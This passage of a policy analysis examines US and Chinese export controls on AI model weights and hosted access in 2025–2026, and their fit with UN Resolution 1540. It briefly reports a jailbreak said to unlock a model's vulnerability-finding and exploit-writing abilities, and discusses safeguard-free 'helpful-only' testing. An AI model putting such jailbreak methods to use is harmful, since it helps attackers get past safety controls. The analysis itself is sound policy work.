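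In the preamble, the bureau described this exclusion as one for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the entry compared training compute, which is an imperfect measure of capability. The bureau itself believed that secret methods let closed developers get more capability out of the same number of operations. In the example, the closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have been excluded even though it might well be more capable than the best open-weight model. A poorly trained closed model at 4 × 10^26 would have remained controlled even if it were weaker than the open one.

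The exclusion also gave foreign developers some influence over American controls. Any developer's published model counted under the entry, so a Chinese company that released a strong enough model would have raised the threshold for closed models in the United States.

### How the rule ended

Soon after taking office, President Trump's administration authorised the Commerce Department to postpone the rule. Gibson Dunn nonetheless advised companies in late January 2025 to prepare, because it expected enough of the framework to survive. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) recorded 67 public comments on the rule. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that it had told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime.

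GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, quotes Commerce's reasons. The department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI innovation. Kharon, a risk-research firm, reported that the bureau also cited "burdensome" regulatory requirements. These objections apply to the whole framework, including chips, and none singles out the control on weights.

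Industry and partner governments had protested too, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by another law firm, Morrison Foerster. Some allies' objections are understandable, because the list of 18 left out many NATO and European Union members, including Poland and Portugal, as well as Israel and Singapore. Gibson Dunn observed that this put close allies in the same tier as countries that US officials often regard as likely routes for evasion. The rule was stricter with these allies on weights than on chips. Their companies could expect approval for chips up to a national quota, which their governments could raise by giving Washington security assurances. For weights, the presumption of denial applied from the first copy, and governments could not ease it through similar assurances.

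The main defence of the rule is in the bureau's own preamble. It said it had chosen the 18 partners because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and because it thought their companies would use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. Gibson Dunn similarly described the middle tier as countries that had not yet adopted the chip export controls Washington wanted, which implies that they could have moved up. The bureau justified a worldwide licence requirement by pointing out that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and that weights would be even easier to pass on. It also argued that the rule left most AI commerce alone, since hosted access, open-weight models and models behind the frontier remained unrestricted.

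The bureau estimated that the whole rule would lead to about 800 additional submissions, and that an ordinary licence application takes half an hour to file. The estimate leaves out the cost of the security conditions and the sales lost to a presumption of denial, which companies probably cared about more. Still, the complaint about burden is weaker for weights than for chips. The bureau's own assessment was that developers already kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves, and the licence exception allowed American companies to hold copies in their data centres abroad. The allies had a better argument, because a Polish company with an excellent data centre could do nothing about where it was headquartered, and the presumption did not take its security into account.

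### When did 4E091 leave the regulations?

The May 2025 announcement did not remove the entry. Commerce told GAO that the framework would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of US rules, until the department had completed a new rulemaking. Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version of its press release, but said in the PDF version that it had "initiated" one.

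Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 to review Commerce's policy of not enforcing the diffusion rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. It also confirmed that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it were not. A company that exported controlled weights without a licence would therefore have broken a regulation still in force, but officials had instructions not to enforce it.

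The bureau had already sent a final rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported. According to the government's regulatory agenda, the plan was to rescind "portions" of the framework and issue a more streamlined replacement. The budget office announced on 13 March that the bureau had withdrawn the draft, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) on the same blog.

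The bureau formally removed the control on weights in a new interim final rule published on 19 November 2026. The rule took effect the same day, though the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster reports that it rescinds most of the diffusion rule, including ECCN 4E091, the entry for weights. It keeps a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips, and it adds new controls on remote access to chips.

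ECCN 4E091 was therefore on the US control list for just over 22 months. If a national listing is enough to make a weapons-capable model's weights "related materials" under Resolution 1540, the United States had duties under the resolution for that whole period, even while it told its officials to ignore the entry. Those duties would have ended on 19 November 2026, unless another listing covers the same weights.

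### Location and non-state actors

The diffusion rule was mainly about where frontier AI is located. The bureau wanted to keep the most advanced weights, and the chip clusters that could produce more of them, in places with a low risk of diversion, and to preserve American leadership in the technology. It also cited terrorists and chemical and biological weapons among its reasons, but the licensing provisions depended on where companies were headquartered and where weights were stored. Resolution 1540, by contrast, aims to keep the means to make weapons from non-state actors, wherever they are.

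The diffusion rule was meant to stop a Chinese government laboratory from obtaining an American model. If weights were related materials, Resolution 1540 would let the laboratory keep its copy but oblige China to guard it against terrorists. A system built on the resolution would therefore need the participation of China, the main country to which the diffusion rule sought to deny weights.

The rule also did little to control copies inside the United States. ECCN 4E091 did not stop an American developer from giving its weights to a poorly secured American company, because no export took place. An extremist group in Ohio that stole them would be the kind of non-state actor the resolution's drafters had in mind. A state that copied the diffusion rule would therefore have implemented mainly the export-control part of paragraph 3.

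Publication is an even larger gap. In a competition between states, a government can reasonably weigh the economic benefits of open-weight models against the help they give a rival, as the bureau did. But publishing a weapons-capable model lets any non-state actor with an internet connection and enough computing power download and run it.

The moving threshold fits the resolution's purpose better. If a terrorist can already download a model that gives good advice on producing a pathogen, requiring a licence for an equally helpful closed model achieves little. But the rule would have to compare how much the models help with weapons. Under the general benchmarks in ECCN 4E091, an open-weight model that caught up in mathematics and programming could have ended controls on a closed model that was still far ahead in virology.

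The worldwide licence and the storage conditions would carry over best, because they depended least on nationality. The bureau acknowledged that some risk of theft remained even when a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls held the weights. A terrorist group seeking the weights would presumably try the worst-guarded copy first, whichever country it was in.

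## How have the United States and China controlled AI models since?

The US government never enforced its control on model weights, but in June 2026 it cut foreigners off from two AI models for up to 18 days, although the weights had not left their developer. By contrast, draft rules that China proposed in October would restrict the transfer of a leading model's weights out of the country but let foreigners keep using the model over the internet.

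### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced models at the time. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the US law firm Mayer Brown. Giving a foreign person access to either model counted as one of these, wherever the person was. The requirement therefore covered access by a bank in Frankfurt, a French student in Boston and the company's own foreign engineers in California.

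Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. Commerce uses it to inform one company that certain transactions need a licence, without changing the published rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department sends such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The government does not publish the letters, and broader public restrictions often follow. The Anthropic directive was new in covering every foreigner in the world.

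Mayer Brown reports that the letter relied on two powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on "military-intelligence" end users, which lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. A Just Security article written before the letter's contents were known had pointed to a different power, over activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations that June, but it would have been of little use here because it covered only weights.

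Reuters obtained the letter and reported that Lutnick feared that military intelligence officials in China, Russia and elsewhere might use the models (Kim Minpyo, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, 2026). The immediate cause seems to have been a "jailbreak", a way to make a model do what its safeguards should block. Executives at Amazon and reviewers at the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, had raised concerns about one, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Press reports described a method that gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The concern was thus cyberattacks by foreign governments, and there is no sign that chemical or biological weapons played a part.

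Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

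Anthropic also pointed out that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups had taken part in thousands of hours of testing before the launch. None of the testers had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities at once. Anthropic did not promise that nobody ever would. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to develop, and it kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to watch for successful ones. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model.

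Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but the government published no evidence to rebut it. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the company's best point, because taking one model off the market achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another. But a demonstration that finds simple flaws does not show that the same technique would fail on harder ones. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The letter's stated grounds neither confirm nor rule this out.

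The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not block foreign nationals alone at such short notice. Its other models stayed available. A provider can estimate a customer's country from an internet address, but not their citizenship, and a company with a Fable account might have employees of a dozen nationalities. To block only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship of a user base that it put at hundreds of millions of people.

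The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version sold to the general public, remained blocked. On 30 June a third letter, which Cyber Security News quotes, ended the licence requirement for both models. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, also records that the order ended on that date.

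By then Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, had sued to have the directive struck down. The licence requirement lasted only 18 days, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

The episode also seems to have affected other developers. On the day of the second letter, another company announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new models first to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to work with the government on new models, but this company had just seen a competitor lose its main product overnight and probably felt some pressure to agree.

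### Is hosted access an export?

Export law developed around things that move, such as machines, blueprints and files, but the weights of a hosted model do not move when someone uses it. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as stretching laws on the transfer of sensitive technology to cover use alone.

Mayer Brown sets out the case against the government. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security consistently held that letting customers use software over the internet is not an export if they receive neither technology nor source code. The opinions are still on the bureau's website, and the cloud industry bases its compliance on them. The diffusion rule was in line with this view, since it added no restrictions on hosted access, even to the models whose weights it controlled.

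Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked this power in June. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

It is also unclear exactly what the government was controlling. US law defines technology as information necessary (the regulations also say "required") for the development, production or use of some item. The letter did not identify the item for which Fable 5 was necessary. The regulations mention "models" as a form that technology can take, but that word has been there since at least 1996 and referred to something else. ECCN 4E091 avoided part of this problem by naming weights. Mayer Brown believes the letter would be the first time Commerce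 treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The choice of countries is also hard to defend. The military-intelligence regulation applies to a short list of states, but the letter used it to require a licence for Canadians and Japanese.

The government has a better argument from the purpose of the law than from its wording. A foreign intelligence officer who wants to break into a power company needs only a model's answers, not its weights. If export control aims to deny certain abilities to certain people, a rule that covers the weights but not the hosted service misses most of the ways people obtain those abilities. Mayer Brown accepts that, given the two models' reported capabilities, the fear that foreign intelligence services would use them had a factual basis. The government could add that officials wrote the advisory opinions before large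 language models existed, when hosted programs did customers' accounts or stored their files and could not write a working cyberattack on request.

A narrower theory treats the model's answer, rather than access to the model, as the export. If a model gives a user in another country a detailed method for making a controlled toxin, information necessary to produce a listed item has crossed a border, and it hardly matters that the model had only just generated it. Mayer Brown suggests something close to this when it says the letter could be read as aimed at the models' offensive output. This theory fits the definition of technology much better. But it would justify controlling only the few answers that contain such information, and would not justify stopping a Canadian from using Fable 5 to draft a contract. A provider could comply by filtering answers, as Anthropic already did.

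Under the law as it stood in June 2026, the critics probably have the stronger case. The government could strengthen its position on one point without new legislation, by publishing technical criteria for the models that worry it. Mayer Brown mentions a temporary category in the US control list, 0Y521, for new items of this kind. Developers would then know which models are covered, but it would still be unclear whether a customer who types a question is receiving an export.

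Whether use counts as export matters for Resolution 1540 because paragraph 3 obliges states to control exports of related materials. If it does, putting weights under the resolution could require a licence system for every foreign customer of a weapons-capable model. On a broad reading of the June letter, a company might also need a licence before a foreign engineer maintained the systems that run the model. If use does not count, the export duty applies when weights move, and states would have to deal with dangerous use in some other way. Paragraph 2 already requires them to forbid anyone from assisting a weapons programme, but it does not specify what safeguards a provider must have.

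### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require companies to get a licence to export the other 26.

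The entry on large models restricts their "core technology" if a model meets any one of three tests. Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article about the draft, lists them:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

"Core technology" must include the weights, because a company cannot install a model on foreign computers without copying its weights there. It presumably also includes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, and unpublished know-how for training the model. The first test uses the same number as ECCN 4E091, but the other two can apply to a model below that number.

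Rong applies the tests to some leading Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which is below the limit, but it meets the third test because it ranks in the top ten. Of the four, only ERNIE 5.0 would face real restrictions, because its weights are closed. The announcement excludes technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose full weights are published under a very permissive licence, and the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

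Other entries do not depend on model size. A model trained on "core data", the most sensitive grade under Chinese data law, could not be exported, and one trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence. Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, stresses that this applies however small the model is. The draft also restricts AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One alternative criterion is the ability to split a job into 20 or more steps with a success rate of at least 90 per cent on each. High-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work would be on the prohibited list instead.

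Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) reproduces the ministry spokesperson's answers on how the rules would treat companies that sell AI abroad. The treatment depends on whether restricted technology moves out of China. If a Chinese company has a restricted closed-weight model and a customer in Jakarta, the customer can send requests to the company's computers in China, or use the model through an app or a website, without any technology being exported. Installing the model on the customer's own servers is an export and needs a licence. Installing it in a cloud that the company itself owns in Indonesia also needs a licence, but the licence is automatic because the ministry regards the risk there as relatively controllable.

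The US diffusion rule made a similar concession for American companies that kept weights in their own data centres abroad, but attached security conditions. In both cases the government was willing to let weights cross a border as long as one of its own companies held them.

The spokesperson also exempted the deployment of "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device. This is hard to reconcile with the test of whether technology moves, since a model that runs on a phone in Jakarta has its weights on that phone. The ministry presumably thinks such models are too small to matter. That may be right for commercial secrets, but developers often distill small models from large ones, and a small model could keep some dangerous knowledge of chemistry or biology.

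The draft is even more lenient on open-weight models. It excludes weights that are already public and offers automatic licences for future open-source releases. The spokesperson described the process as nearly immediate, with export allowed once the company files. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) made this point in its summary of the new rules. Stricter limits had seemed possible earlier in the year. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reported that the ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign users' ability to download weights, while still letting them use the models. The October draft largely dropped the limits on downloads and kept foreign users' access to the models.

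#### The registration duty

The restrictions are a draft, but since the day the announcement appeared, anyone exporting a technology on the proposed list has had to register with the ministry first. Registration is required when a Chinese owner transfers the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. The exporter must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price.

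Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. Companies therefore seem to register the publication of new weights, although weights that are already public are exempt. Within a week, two major developers had gone through the process without visible delay.

Unlike the diffusion rule's licence exception and the June directive, registration gives the state a record of who is sending which model to whom. The record covers only exports, so a developer that keeps five copies of its weights in China has nothing to register. A developer that releases an open-weight model cannot list its recipients.

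Comments on the draft closed on 15 November 2026. The announcement gives no date for the final catalogue, and the registration duty continues until that catalogue takes effect.

#### What the draft is for

Much of the Chinese debate was about ownership. Rong traces the draft partly to Manus, a company that developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Manus agreed to sell itself to Meta for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. Under the new rules, a similar sale would require registration now. Once the catalogue is final, it would require a licence if the technology is on the restricted list. Rong calls this putting "technological sovereignty" first.

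The spokesperson also gave a reason much closer to Resolution 1540 for the draft's ban on exporting tools that use AI to write and alter malicious code. Such tools, the spokesperson said, could endanger China and humanity if "non-state actors" or other malicious parties obtained them. The draft also prohibits the export of certain technologies involving pathogenic microorganisms, on grounds of biosecurity. But the ministry's explanation does not mention the risk that a general-purpose model might help someone grow a pathogen, and none of the three tests for large models measures that ability.

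Yuyuan Tantian says that American rules sort countries into friends and rivals, while the Chinese draft controls a type of transaction, using published figures that any company can check. The contrast is partly fair, since the draft has no equivalent of the diffusion rule's 18 partners and the ministry says the draft is not aimed at any country. But China promises easier exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and its licensing officials can still consider a buyer's nationality when deciding whether to approve the export of a restricted model.

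### The US rule on remote use of chips

The rule that removed ECCN 4E091 in November 2026 also dealt with remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the aim was to stop customers from getting round existing chip controls by using data centres in third countries. For example, a Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips may be able to rent time on them in Malaysia.

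The rule attaches the duty to the chips and does not treat the renting as an export, so it avoids the legal argument that the June directive provoked. As Morrison Foerster explain, a seller needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A data centre that changes its customers later can also come under the rule. Operators that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This provision comes close to regulating the service directly.

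"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For the 16-bit numbers common in AI, the limit works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second.

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, so the limit corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together. At 40 per cent of full speed, a fairly typical rate in training, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is strict for companies that want to train large models.

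The rule does not stop someone who already has a copy of the weights from running them. A server with eight H100s counts as about 127,000 units, around one per cent of the limit, and one or two such servers can run many capable models. The rule also applies only to customers connected with the listed countries. A group in Europe that had stolen or downloaded a weapons-capable model could rent the machines to run it without triggering the rule.

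### Custody, use and non-state actors

The June directive mainly controlled use of the models. Its wording also covered the weights, since sending them to a foreigner would have been an export of the model, but Anthropic was not sending them to anyone. The directive did not require the company to guard the weights better or count its copies. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, everyone lost access to the two models, including would-be weapons makers. Resolution 1540 defines non-state actors without regard to citizenship, but if Anthropic had been able to apply the directive by nationality, an American extremist would have kept full access while a vaccine researcher in Toronto lost it.

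Even so, the episode showed that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn on the day it asks. That power would be valuable if a tester discovered that a public model would reliably coach novices through making a nerve agent. The letter of 26 June was also better suited than the first to keeping models from terrorists, because it admitted particular organisations together with their foreign staff, which is roughly how a state with that worry would want to vet users.

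China's draft mostly controls who holds the weights, and only when they are sent abroad. A Chinese developer would need official permission to give a foreign buyer the weights of a restricted closed model, which closes one path by which a thief might steal them from a badly secured company. The draft does nothing about theft from the developer itself, and it leaves safeguards on hosted use to the provider. A company could also publish the same weights with an automatic licence, so a terrorist group might obtain a model that an Indonesian bank had needed a licence to install.

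Custody of the weights probably matters more than controls on use for keeping a weapon from a non-state actor, because every control on use depends on custody. A provider can improve a filter after a jailbreak, but it can't recover a stolen copy. Custody alone would not prevent misuse by the provider's ordinary customers, who far outnumber the people able to steal a frontier model. A government would therefore need both a duty on developers to protect weights at home and safeguards on hosted use that depend on what a user is trying to do. The American and Chinese measures of 2026 include neither the duty nor the safeguards.

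China's draft could nonetheless have a legal effect its drafters may not have intended, because the catalogue is a national control list. If the ministry adopts the entry on large models, and some of the closed models it covers could help with a weapon, their weights would appear to count as related materials under Resolution 1540, at least for China. China would then have to account for those weights and protect them at home, beyond having an export catalogue and a registration form.

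## Which models' weights should be covered?

An exporter must be able to tell whether a control list covers its product. China's draft would decide this for large models by training compute, number of parameters or a place in the world's top ten, while ECCN 4E091 used training compute alone. None of these criteria shows whether a model could help someone make a weapon, which is what matters for Resolution 1540. A government could test for this directly, but the tests are slow and their results are often hard to interpret.

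| Criterion | Who could measure it | When | How a developer could fall outside it without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, with a rough check by whoever runs the data centre | Before training, as an estimate | Use better training methods, or build on someone else's model |
| Parameter count | Anyone who has the files | Once the developer has settled the design | Train a smaller model for longer |
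| World rank | Whoever compiles the ranking | After the model and its rivals have taken the same tests | Stay out of the tests, or wait for rivals to overtake |
| Tested ability to help with weapons | Testers with full access to the model | After most of the training | Test half-heartedly, or choose tests the model will fail |

### Parameter count and world rank

Parameter count is the easiest of the four to verify. An inspector who finds a file of weights on a seized server can count them in seconds, whereas the file normally doesn't record how many operations training took. But developers choose how large to make a model. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a developer with 6 × 10^25 operations could train two trillion weights on five trillion fragments, or one trillion weights on ten trillion. Only the larger model would meet China's two-trillion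 test, but the smaller one would probably be better, because the larger would have been trained on too little text for its size.

A rule based on rank, such as one covering the top ten models, would not need revising as models improve, but a model's rank does not determine how dangerous it is. If twelve models could help a novice make a toxin, a top-ten rule would leave at least two of them uncontrolled. It would also control ten models even if none of them could do this. A model that fell from tenth to eleventh place would lose its controlled status even though its weights had not changed.

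The order is also fragile. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, while the best score was rising by about 0.55 units a year, so the tenth model was only four or five months behind the first. Some of Anthropic's models did better than the scale predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images, so a different mix of tests could have reordered the list.

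*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way degrees Celsius do. A ranking needs only an order, so this objection has less force here than it would against a fixed pass mark. Someone would still have to choose the tests, and virology would probably be a small part of them.

### Does the compute threshold still work?

Training compute has become the usual criterion in AI regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three reasons why the measure is popular: there are fairly authoritative methods for counting operations, developers can estimate the total before training starts, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. Few companies train models with this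 much compute, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that each does so only once or twice a year, so the burden on industry is small.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Figures from Anthropic cast doubt on the second condition, at least for a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. These include models that set new performance records, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure covers the later stages of training as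 well as the first.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss fairly capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). His remark is notable because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a lower threshold would probably cover more of its models than of theirs.

However, the disclosure does not prove that a weapons-capable model lies below the line. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and the Mythos and Fable models, which Anthropic considers its most dangerous, could be among them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Fable 5 might have needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods introduced since then make training about three times as efficient. If both guesses are right, a developer could now train an equally good model with about 10^26 operations.

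#### The effect of better algorithms

Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly this kind of improvement happens. In their statistical model, a model's capability C depends on its training compute F and on a term b for the quality of the methods:

C = k × ln(F) + b.

The constant k, which measures how much extra compute helps, averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

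e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take, in two years,

10^26 ÷ 6² = 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24.

By then, a developer could use less than 3 per cent of the operations to match a model that had only just reached the threshold, which would be well below even the European threshold. To keep covering the same capability, a government would have to divide its threshold by six every year.

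The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50, mostly because k differed so much between the Llama families. Over two years, the equivalent of 10^26 could therefore be anywhere from 4 × 10^22 to 10^26. Their method assumes that progress is equally fast for small and large models, which they did not have enough data to test. It also measures general ability, so the compute needed to acquire knowledge of pathogens may have fallen at a different rate.

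Some gains in ability barely show in the early, compute-heavy part of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, according to Radar Digital, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Reinforcement learning, which later rewards a model for successful answers, can account for such a difference. The operations it uses count toward a total like the one in ECCN 4E091, but they may add much more ability than the same number of operations in initial training.

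*Beyond Training* (2026) summarises work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to build a frontier-level model below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge a model that is already trained, or let the finished model use more compute on each question. The fourth needs no further training, so someone with stolen weights could do it too by running the model for longer.

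#### Would a lower line help?

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. At a sixfold annual gain, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of progress (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years), after which the government would have to lower the threshold again. Meanwhile, ordinary growth in computing would bring more models above it, including many that have little to do with biology.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundred times below leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened his first point, since it put most of one leading company's new models at less than ten times the threshold, and possibly below it. His point about smaller developers is harder to dismiss, because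 large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily.

Nobody has found an obviously correct compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, only four of which give thresholds. Their thresholds for prohibiting training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and their thresholds for licensing or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25.

### Small biological models

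Specialised models can be far smaller than any of these proposals assume. Training a model with one billion weights on a trillion fragments of genetic sequence would take about 6 × 10^21 operations, some 17,000 times fewer than 10^26. Such a model might still suggest changes to a protein that a chatbot could not. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but the model in this example would fall below that too.

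A model may need little computing to design dangerous chemicals. In 2021 the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals took software that normally steered its drug candidates away from toxicity and made it favour toxicity instead. In under six hours the software proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The company made none of them, and much more than a molecular structure is needed to produce a weapon. Still, a compute threshold low enough to cover such software would also cover a large part of academic science.

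Training data might be a better trigger for these models. A government could require a test for any model, whatever its size, that was trained on a substantial amount of data about dangerous human pathogens. Developers could avoid the test by leaving out that data and letting someone else add it later, so the duty to test would have to apply to whoever did the further training.

### How would a capability test work?

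The most direct test compares what people can do with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives the example of novices simulating the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. Testers measure how much the model improves the success rate.

Suppose each group has 30 people, and 12 succeed with the model while 6 succeed without it. The success rate has doubled, from 20 to 40 per cent. The standard error of the difference is

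√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.115,

so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points. The result is compatible with no help at all and with a great deal. With 300 people in each group the interval would narrow to between 13 and 27 points, but recruiting and supervising 600 novices for laboratory work would be extremely expensive.

A law that uses such a test must therefore say who bears the burden of proof. If a small trial is inconclusive, the weights stay uncontrolled when the government has to show that the model helps, but are controlled when the developer has to show that it does not. The second rule seems safer because nobody can recall leaked weights, but it would also control some harmless models whose developers could not afford a large enough trial.

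The result also depends on what the people without the model are allowed to use. If they have only textbooks, the measured effect of a new model may include help that anyone can already download. If they have last year's best open-weight model, each new release may seem to add little, and a series of releases that all pass the test could end in a very dangerous model. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* favours judging models individually by the risk they add to what is already available, with independent oversight. Testers could run both comparisons, but the law would have to specify which one determines whether a model is covered.

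#### Testing without the safeguards

Tests that inform a decision about whether to cover a model's weights should be run without the model's safeguards, because these would not stop a thief. Testers would need a "helpful-only" version of the model. Ideally, they would also fine-tune it on relevant scientific data, using roughly the money and skill they expect a thief to have.

The tests could underestimate or overestimate what an attacker could do with the weights. A brief or clumsy test would miss abilities that a determined attacker could bring out later, and better software tools might make the same weights more useful a year after the test. But a first-rate team of engineers might get results that no terrorist group could match. The tests also create new copies of the model in its most dangerous form, and these copies need at least as much protection as the original.

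#### Expert judgement

Some steps towards a weapon are too dangerous or too slow to test, so experts have to judge the model's answers. They can spot a plausible protocol that would fail in practice, which an automated benchmark may miss. But they also know what to ask and which mistakes to ignore, so they may overestimate how much a novice would gain. Experts also disagree with each other, as Anthropic's chemistry experts did over Mythos 5.1. The people who know most about weapons often work for governments and can't publish their reasons, so a developer would find it difficult to challenge a listing in court.

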